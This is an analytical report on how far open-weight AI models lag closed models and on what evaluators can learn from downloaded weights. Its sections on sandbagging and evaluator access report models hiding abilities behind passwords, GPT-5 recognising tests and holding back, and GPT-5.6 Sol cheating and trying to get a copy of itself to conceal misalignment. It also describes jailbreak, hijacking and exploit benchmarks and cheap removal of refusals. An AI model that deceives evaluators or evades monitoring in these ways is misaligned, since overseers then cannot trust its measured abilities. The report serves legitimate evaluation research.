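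One weakness of ARC-AGI-2 is that its tasks are "semi-private", meaning that a limited number of outside parties may have seen them. Evaluators usually test closed models by sending the questions to the developer's servers, while CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers. Any leak would therefore be more likely to help the closed models, though there is no evidence that one affected these scores.

Critics can also object to the mix of benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. This prevents it from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it doesn't settle whether the mix is fair. Abstract reasoning, for which CAISI's results table lists only ARC-AGI-2, counts for as much as all of mathematics. Someone who mainly wanted a model for mathematics would see almost no lag. But the best models now score close to 100% on these maths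 tests, so a near tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

CAISI's cost comparison used a narrower set of models. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI wanted a reference model of similar ability and price, and the two models' aggregate scores are close, at 749 and 800. But because the filter removes every expensive American model, the comparison can't show how much a customer would save by switching from one of those. V4 Pro was still cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The filter doesn't affect the eight-month figure, which CAISI calculated separately.

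The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, and contrasts this with Artificial Analysis' index, where the gap has stayed fairly constant. In its text, CAISI claims only that the American lead tends to be about eight months. If progress speeds up on both sides, the gap in points can widen while the lead in months stays the same.

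CAISI's results don't fit the suspicion of bias very well, although the suspicion is reasonable after the 2025 announcement. In 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026, it published the finding that DeepSeek was usually cheaper. Its estimate of eight months is also not far from the six and seven months that METR, which is not part of any government, had estimated for earlier DeepSeek models.

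### GLM-5.2's abilities and safeguards

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release and published it nine days later. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capabilities to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six is hard to interpret because CAISI had changed the tests, and that change probably explains part of the drop. The 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score include none for abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 was also barely ahead of V4 Pro on most of the benchmarks used for both. On PortBench it scored 41.7% against V4 Pro's 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

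Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Either training on public benchmarks or a real weakness in long programming tasks could produce this pattern, and the scores alone can't distinguish between them.

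To test hacking ability, CAISI used ExploitBench, in which a model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. For each of 41 vulnerabilities, the model earns credit for every stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running its own code. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%.

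GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on whether a request looked malicious. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to develop a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

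GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it, though they hid several kinds of malicious task in emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. After the 2025 results for DeepSeek, this is good evidence that open-weight models are not inherently poor at resisting hijacking.

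### AISI's comparison of hacking ability

AISI published its comparison of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models the same month. It included simulated attacks on whole networks as well as the 70 short tasks, which cover skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

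AISI found the same match for GLM-5.2 at all four difficulty levels. The evidence is weakest at the hardest level, because only eight of the 70 tasks need an expert with ten or more years of experience, so each of them is worth 12.5 percentage points of that level's score.

The main network simulation was the 32-step attack on which the institutes later tested Kimi K3. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested. V4 Pro was further behind on this simulation.

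AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer network simulations than short tasks. The simulations also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These advantages were the same for every model, so they affect comparisons between models less than they affect predictions about real attacks.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The new range is lower but overlaps it. AISI warns against extending the trend. The open-weight models had caught up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier, but not with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

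The open-weight models were cheaper to run at the developers' advertised prices. A full-length network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. On tasks that a model solves only occasionally, the extra attempts could make up for some of its weakness.

### Why the estimates differ

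CAISI's eight-month figure and AISI's four-to-seven-month range measure different things. CAISI combined five domains and compared V4 Pro with the American frontier. AISI tested only hacking, and its range comes from matching GLM-5.2 with closed models of similar ability. When CAISI looked at GLM-5.2's hacking ability alone, it matched the model with Opus 4.6, as AISI had for the short tasks.

| Test | Open-weight model | What it covered | Closest match | Lag |
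|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Autonomous tasks | Mid-2024 models | About 6 months |
| METR, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Autonomous tasks and AI research | o1-preview on autonomous tasks | About 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
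| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

Other groups' estimates for hacking are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, timed ten security professionals and used METR's method to estimate that open models are 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

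A single benchmark can show a much smaller gap. When Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, only four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute scored GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*).

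Comparisons also depend on which closed models are tested. In November 2026, A Security planted flaws in newly made web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic, and included cheaper ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up with the best closed models.

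When the frontier moves fast, a model can be only three months behind and still be much weaker. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December. Around the same time, the model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

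### American models with their filters off

As in the joint test of Kimi K3, CAISI's capability charts for GLM-5.2 compare the public download with American models run without their system-level safeguards (here Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5). Outsiders can't get such versions without the developer's help. All the models kept their model-level safeguards.

| | American closed models | Open-weight models |
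|---|---|---|
| System-level safeguards in capability tests | Off | None added |
| System-level safeguards in safeguard tests | On | None added |
| Model-level safeguards | On | On |
| Version available to the public | Filters on | Same as the one tested |

This set-up suits a comparison of ability, but it overstates the American lead in what the public can do with each model. The public versions of the American models would block some of the hacking tasks, while anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.2 exactly as CAISI did.

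The limited elicitation by AISI and METR also tends to make open-weight models look weaker than they are. CAISI did not try removing GLM-5.2's refusals, but refusals probably lowered the open-weight models' scores only slightly, since GLM-5.2 never refused on ExploitBench and V4 Pro complied after a few retries. The American models' trained refusals may have lowered their scores too, which would make the measured gap in ability too small. Overall, though, the measured gap is probably somewhat too large.

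CAISI turned the American models' filters back on for the safeguard tests, to match what the public gets. That is the right set-up for measuring protection, but it means the two sets of results aren't for the same product. GPT-5.5's filters were off for ExploitBench and on for the safeguard tests.

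## What the weights reveal and what the developer still holds

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using the weights and instructions Z.ai had published. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have given any outsider that much control over a closed model. But an evaluator who partners with the developer learns things that aren't in the download, such as how the developer trained the model and what went wrong when its own staff used it.

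### Three evaluators on one scale

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of an evaluator's access: access to the model, information about it, and time.

An evaluator can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends text to the model and reads its replies, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access also gives the evaluator some internal values, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, and lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives the evaluator all the internal values and allows any kind of further training.

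The developer can disclose information about the training data, the deployed product's settings and tools, the developer's own tests, or the safeguards. Disclosure on each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. Access time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

The table places three real evaluations on this scale.

| | Public API: Epoch AI and Gemini 3 Pro | Downloaded weights: CAISI and GLM-5.2 | Partnership: METR and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
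|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box | White-box | Black-box, with an early checkpoint and some visible reasoning |
| Training | Published information | Published information | Assurances about what training rewarded |
| Deployment | Published information | Published settings and prompts | Assurances about how OpenAI used the model internally |
| Developer's own tests | Published scores | Published scores | Unpublished scores, and an assurance that no known evidence contradicted METR's results |
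| Safeguards | The developer's filters apply | No filters in the download | An assurance that humans oversee security-critical work |
| Time before release | None | None | About two weeks |

Charnock and colleagues also combine the three aspects into overall access levels. The lowest, AL1, consists of black-box access, minimal information and at least 20 working days. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. CAISI therefore doesn't reach even AL1 for GLM-5.2, although it had the deepest possible access to the model, because a download comes with no earlier checkpoints, no statements about the developer's internal tests and no time with the model before release.

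METR's partnership also falls short of AL1 because METR had too little time. Short periods are common. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is therefore more useful to compare a download with a partnership on each aspect separately than by overall level. Charnock and colleagues designed the scale mainly for tests of closed models before release and suggest using it as a menu.

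### A fixed copy, separate from the service

A closed service can change between two tests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark that tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. Performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat that part of the comparison.

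A partnership doesn't prevent this problem. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second checkpoint was final. On 12 November, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on 14 November.

An evaluator with downloaded weights can start testing at any time and repeat a test on the same model years later. Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers to store their own copy of the weights if they can and to report their hardware and software, which can change a model's behaviour.

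Downloading the weights also separates the model from the service around it. A reply from a closed chat service may depend on a hidden system prompt, a web search or a filter as well as on the model, and outsiders can't reliably tell which was responsible. An evaluator who runs the weights knows everything that surrounds the model, but the results describe only the model in that set-up.

The evaluator also has full control over sampling, the step in which software picks each token from the probabilities the model has calculated. Being able to read these probabilities can save a lot of runs. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of giving a certain one-word answer, and an evaluator with black-box access tries to measure this by asking the question n times. The standard error of the estimate is

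√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

If a model gives a certain answer 3% of the time and an evaluator samples it 100 times, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, more than half the rate itself. There is also a 5% chance (0.97^100) that the answer never appears. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities could read the 3% from a single run. This works less well for long tasks, because a model can reach the same result in many ways and the evaluator has to sample them.

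Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read all the reasoning it writes before answering. Outsiders need OpenAI's permission to read the raw reasoning of its models. METR (2026) received that permission for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. For GPT-5, METR saw the reasoning in only some of its tests, and Apollo Research had rate-limited access.

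### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations what the model is doing. For example, a probe might detect signs of deception even when the model's answer looks normal.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest that tested probes and other methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A red team built models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team tried to identify which models were sandbagging. The red team made some of its models imitate weaker ones, and black-box methods failed to detect these. Probes showed promise, but the blue team had trouble interpreting and calibrating them and could not properly validate them.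 Harmless quirks that the red team had added to some models also set off false alarms in several detection methods.

The evidence is similar for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, but an attacker could design a backdoor to evade them. White-box methods also work better when combined with an audit of the training data, which the developer of an open-weight model may keep private. Michaelov and colleagues likewise judge open weights to be only "sometimes" sufficient for studying a model's internal mechanisms, because some questions also require the data or the training code.

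### Training the model further

A determined user of an open-weight model can train it further, so an evaluator who wants to know what such a user could achieve has good reason to do the same. OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it. Outsiders can do it any time after release, and it need not cost much. Researchers evaluating the safety of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ran a fine-tuning experiment for $500, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. They concluded that even careful safety testing by the developer can't stop a motivated person from removing a model's protections after release.

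Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the refusals trained into it, so CAISI calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound. The results measure how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone, and modifying the weights could make misuse easier. GLM-5.2 refused more of the sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models did, but this mostly matters for users and hosts who leave the model unmodified.

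Further training can also settle questions about ability. In its report on DeepSeek-V3, METR speculated that much more elicitation, including training the model as an agent, wouldn't significantly change its results. But it also speculated that basic training of this kind could significantly increase V3's abilities as an agent, which is hard to reconcile with the first guess. The weights were public, so METR could have trained the model to find out, but it did only basic elicitation.

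### Test questions the developer never sees

When an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but developers don't always offer this protection. The version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with reasoning METR could read came without "zero data retention", so to use it METR had to accept that OpenAI might store its tasks.

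FrontierMath consists of 350 very hard mathematics problems, all but 12 of them private. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, for data security. It first checked on public benchmarks that the model did as well on Fireworks as on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 of the 290 easier problems and retried each until it got an answer. The smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large (√(290/100)).

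DeepSeek did not receive the questions, but Fireworks did. An evaluator that runs the weights on its own machines, as CAISI does, keeps its questions from both companies.

Private hosting can't protect questions that a developer already has. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see these problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI planned to share only the questions in that set, so that it could test all models on problems whose solutions no developer had. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but when FrontierMath is used to compare DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's, OpenAI owns most of the questions and DeepSeek has seen almost none of them.

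### What a download leaves out

The most important omission is usually the training data. An evaluator who knew its contents could check for dangerous topics the model might have learned about, or for the evaluator's own test questions. But partnerships don't usually provide it either. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appears to have told evaluators more than basic facts about its data, such as which topics it excluded.

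A download also normally contains only the finished model, not the checkpoints the developer saved during training. Testing a series of checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared and therefore which stage of training probably caused it. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers run black-box and white-box tests after the first stage of training, during the later stages, and in between. Outsiders can't test most open-weight models at those points.

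Developers also know how to get the best performance from their own models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents. Z.ai published the prompt that raised GLM-5.2's maths scores, but an evaluator can't know whether a developer has withheld better techniques. A developer's own setup doesn't always work best. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, the length of tasks it had an even chance of completing was estimated at less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for different kinds of work.

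Developers can also keep quiet about incidents. OpenAI monitored GPT-5.6 Sol during internal use and told METR what it found. In some cases, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. An evaluator is unlikely to see something like this in a few weeks of tests. If Moonshot or DeepSeek has seen similar behaviour, the weights don't contain a record of it.

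Finally, the weights don't include the safeguards around the developer's own service. For GPT-5, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation concerns biology, and a slower reasoning model that then decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI can also ban users who keep asking for dangerous information. Someone who tests only an open model's weights learns nothing about any similar system its developer runs.

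*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small study, tested Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's service, with the company's filter on, and from the official weights on another company's servers, without the filter. The model's reasoning was on in the first set-up and off in the second, so any difference in results may not be due to the filter.

### Checking for contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. The model can then score well from memory. An outsider who can't search the data has to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers.

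METR looked for signs that DeepSeek-V3 had memorised the GPQA-Diamond benchmark by testing it on original, rewritten and unpublished questions. OpenAI's o1 rewrote the questions, and GPQA's creators had picked the 18 unpublished ones at random. METR asked each question four times, and gave the same questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison. A model that had memorised the benchmark should score lower on the rewritten questions, the unpublished ones, or both.

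None of the models showed such a drop, and DeepSeek-V3 did about 10% better on the unpublished questions. METR concluded that contamination was also less likely to have affected DeepSeek's other published scores.

The rewritten questions are good at detecting whether a model has memorised the exact wording of the originals, because such a model would probably have trouble with a paraphrase. But a model that had learned the fact behind the answer could still get the paraphrase right, because the answer is the same.

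The unpublished questions avoid this weakness, but there are only 18 of them. If a model can answer 60% of all questions of this kind, its score on 18 randomly chosen ones would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 18)). Asking each question four times doesn't help much, because the main source of error is which questions happen to be in the set. If DeepSeek-V3 scored 10 points higher on the unpublished questions, the 95% interval for the true difference would run from roughly 14 points lower to 34 points higher.

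METR's check can rule out that DeepSeek-V3's score came mostly from memory, but not that contamination raised it by five or ten points. The other models also did better on the unpublished questions, which suggests that those questions are slightly easier. If so, contamination could have raised the score by somewhat more without the check detecting it.

Few benchmark studies account for such margins. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

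METR's check also can't detect whether a developer trained its model on thousands of new GPQA-style questions, because such a model would do well on the unpublished questions too. Its score would exaggerate how well it does on science problems that look different, though some people would call this training legitimate learning.

A developer could largely settle whether a model was trained on the test questions by letting an evaluator search the training data for them. Charnock and colleagues include such searches in their most comprehensive category of disclosure, but no company seems to offer them. For now, the best protection is a large private benchmark that the evaluator runs on its own machines, such as CAISI's PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did much worse on PortBench than the leading American models.

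### Deliberate underperformance

Even after an evaluator rules out contamination, which makes scores too high, sandbagging can make them too low. A developer could train a model to hide an ability, as the red team did in the auditing contest. A model could also detect that it is being tested and hold back for reasons of its own. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid having its capabilities removed, in tests designed to provoke deception.

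METR admits that its tests of DeepSeek-V3 "aren't robust to intentional sandbagging". This was probably not a serious gap in February 2025. DeepSeek-V3 seemed unaware that it was an AI model and often repeated the same failed action, which doesn't suggest a strategy for deceiving its evaluators. But such clumsiness is weak evidence about whether a developer has suppressed a particular skill.

METR had much more information when it evaluated GPT-5 over three weeks in the summer of 2025, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. METR used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to search the reasoning from 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. But when METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they found that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was in a test and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working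 on. In others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organization.

METR therefore couldn't rely on the model being unaware of the test. It also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about how the company had trained GPT-5 and what it knew about the model. The table compares OpenAI's answers with what an evaluator could find out from the weights alone.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR | What an evaluator with only the weights could do |
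|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage GPT-5 to hide information or mislead evaluators | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Train the model further to look for hidden abilities, but not see what earlier training rewarded |
| GPT-5 was not much better than earlier models at sandbagging or sabotage | METR's measurements fit the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | Compare the model with earlier ones, if their weights are public too |
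| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique that would drastically improve performance | Compare results with published scores |

The first answer affects how much METR could learn from reading the reasoning. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model might stop cheating, or it might only stop mentioning it. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore much better evidence if the evaluator knows that the developer didn't train it to look that way. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning but may not know whether the developer trained it to look innocent.

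METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities. But it warned that a sufficiently capable model could defeat tests like these, and that evaluators might then need stronger methods, such as further training.

METR still has only OpenAI's word for the answers. When it used a longer version of the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later in 2025, METR stated that it hadn't independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true. Readers of the GPT-5 report can't judge the exact answers for themselves either, because METR removed some details and specific language about the checklist from the public version, according to a LessWrong comment by METR's Lucas Sato.

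Searching the reasoning can also miss sandbagging. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had visible reasoning from only 81 runs. It used a monitor based on GPT-5 on 51 of these, and its staff read the other 30. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR would therefore probably have noticed if the model had openly planned to sandbag in many runs, but it could more easily have missed sandbagging that was rare or left no trace in the reasoning.

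By June 2026, METR was also worried that it would be unable to tell whether a future model that seemed to misbehave much less was more trustworthy or only better at avoiding detection. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and conceal misbehaviour, and took some comfort from this because OpenAI's monitoring had evidently been able to catch such behaviour. METR considers it impossible to settle the question with traditional tests before release, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which neither published weights nor METR's partnership provided.

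### Whether deeper access makes up for missing information

Supporters of open weights can rightly reply that a download gives evaluators deeper access to the model itself than most partnerships do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. Their survey relied on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements. Some companies have offered a little more than black-box access. OpenAI has let outsiders train a model on their own data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of how the classifiers work.

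In practice, though, evaluators of open-weight models have often used much less access than they had. METR tested DeepSeek-V3, whose weights were public, with only black-box access through another company's servers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in refusals in place, and AISI did no elicitation specific to the open-weight models in its July comparison. Training a model of this size takes more computing power than running it, and it takes staff who know how. AISI has a team whose transparency research partly depends on having weights, but few other evaluators have such a team.

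Deeper access could be especially helpful against sandbagging when evaluators use it. In the auditing contest, training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. Other people can repeat this experiment, while a checklist depends on the developer's honesty and on what its staff know. The method requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended tasks. Models locked with a password may also be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself to hold back. Even so, further training is probably a better way to find out whether an open-weight model has a hidden ability than relying on the developer's assurance that it has none.

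The weights are much less helpful for questions about the model's past, such as what the developer trained it on, whether training shaped its reasoning, and how it behaved inside the company. Charnock and colleagues note that the different aspects of access don't appear to substitute for each other. Their example shows why weights matter, since a backdoor can be very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has the full training data. Information from the developer matters too, because even full access to the finished model won't reveal an incident that the developer never reported.

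DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot could answer many of these questions with little effort or risk. OpenAI took five days to answer the most critical parts of METR's checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a developer that has decided to publish its weights has fewer secrets to protect. The answers would in some respects be as hard to verify as OpenAI's. But an evaluator with the weights could train the model further to test at least one of them, the claim that the developer hadn't suppressed any abilities.

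## Licences and laws that apply to testing without an agreement

An evaluator who trains a downloaded model to drop its refusals, or asks it for a working exploit, needs a legal right to do so. For most leading open-weight models, the licence gives that right to everyone. The licences differ mainly in what they require of companies that sell access to the model, though a few also restrict what users may do with it. Other rules apply to hosted services, dangerous material, published reports and dealings with Chinese companies.

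### What the licences permit

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a widely used software licence. Anyone who obtains a copy may "deal in the Software without restriction", including using, modifying and selling it. The only condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence has no terms on testing or publishing results, but neither needs separate permission, because running a test is a use of the software and reporting the scores doesn't copy it. Software companies that want to stop customers from publishing benchmark results explicitly ban it in their terms. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after an academic whose tests embarrassed the database company Oracle. The MIT, Kimi and Llama licences have no such clause.

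Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added requirement, which appears in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License*. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the model's name. This doesn't affect evaluators, who don't have products of that size.

Moonshot AI wrote a separate licence for Kimi K3. It again lets people use the model "without restriction", subject to a few conditions. It expressly covers the weights and the right to "run, deploy, fine-tune" them, whereas the MIT text refers only to software and its documentation. Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", since the new licence also restricts large hosting businesses.

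That restriction applies to "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. A company in this business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose" if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months, an average of about $1.7 million a month. K3's licence also keeps the rule about displaying the name, which applies the same $20 million figure to one product's revenue in a month. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the 12-month threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

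Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is more restrictive. It lets users "use, reproduce, distribute, copy" and modify the model, but they must follow a separate acceptable use policy. Meta can end the agreement if a user breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. Unlike the MIT and Kimi licences, it also requires users to indemnify Meta, so an evaluator may have to pay if their test harms someone who then sues Meta. The use policy also withholds the licence for Llama 3.2's image-reading versions from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. A researcher living in Paris therefore has no licence to run those versions, even for a safety test.

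Meta's newer models have different licence terms. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta published Muse Spark's weights on 15 October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, academic researchers and independent developers can use the model for free, but companies earning over $20 million a year need a separate licence to sell access to it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a smaller Meta model under Apache 2.0, another standard licence with no use policy. An evaluator therefore has to check each model's licence, even when the developer is the same.

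| Model | Running and modifying | Testing and publishing results | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (MIT) | Permitted | Permitted | Nobody |
| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | Permitted | Permitted | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 (own licence) | Permitted | Permitted | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in yearly revenue, for commercial use |
| Llama 3.2 (community licence) | Permitted within the use policy | No ban on publishing, but some misuse tests may break the use policy | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model |
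| Muse Spark Open (as Financial Express describes it) | Permitted | Free for academic research | Companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue that sell access |

### One test of Kimi K3, three contracts

Suppose an American non-profit with a budget of $5 million wants to test Kimi K3. It first runs the weights on its own servers, then pays a commercial host to run them, and finally uses Moonshot's service.

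When the non-profit runs K3 itself, it is bound by the K3 licence, which lets it run the model, train it further and publish its findings without telling Moonshot. The licence's hosting clause doesn't apply, because the non-profit doesn't sell access to models and earns too little to be covered. If it rents the servers, its contract with the cloud company probably forbids attacks on other people's systems.

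The licence may restrict large developers that want to test K3. It exempts internal use from the hosting clause, but defines internal use as use that doesn't make the model, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities" available to third parties. A company that published transcripts from its tests would be sharing outputs, so it might lose the exemption. Anthropic, a rival of Moonshot's, sells access to its models and earns far more than $20 million a year. Its right to test K3 and publish transcripts would depend on whether the test had a "commercial purpose", which the licence doesn't define. The clause was presumably written with cloud companies in mind, but Moonshot could use it to argue that some competitors need its agreement.

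When the non-profit pays a commercial host, its contract is with the host. It never receives a copy of the weights, so it doesn't become a licensee under the K3 licence. If the host earns more than $20 million a year, the host, not the non-profit, needs an agreement with Moonshot and would be in breach without one. The non-profit's test could still be cut short if the host had to withdraw the model.

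Hosts can also add their own terms, so a tester can face more restrictions on a hosted copy than on a download of the same model. Databricks, a data and AI company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models or their outputs to develop or improve anything that competes with them. This shouldn't affect a non-profit that only publishes a report, but a rival developer that used the results to improve its own model could break the rule. NVIDIA applies its own trial terms and model agreement to the copy of GLM-5.2 on its service, and lists the MIT licence only as additional information.

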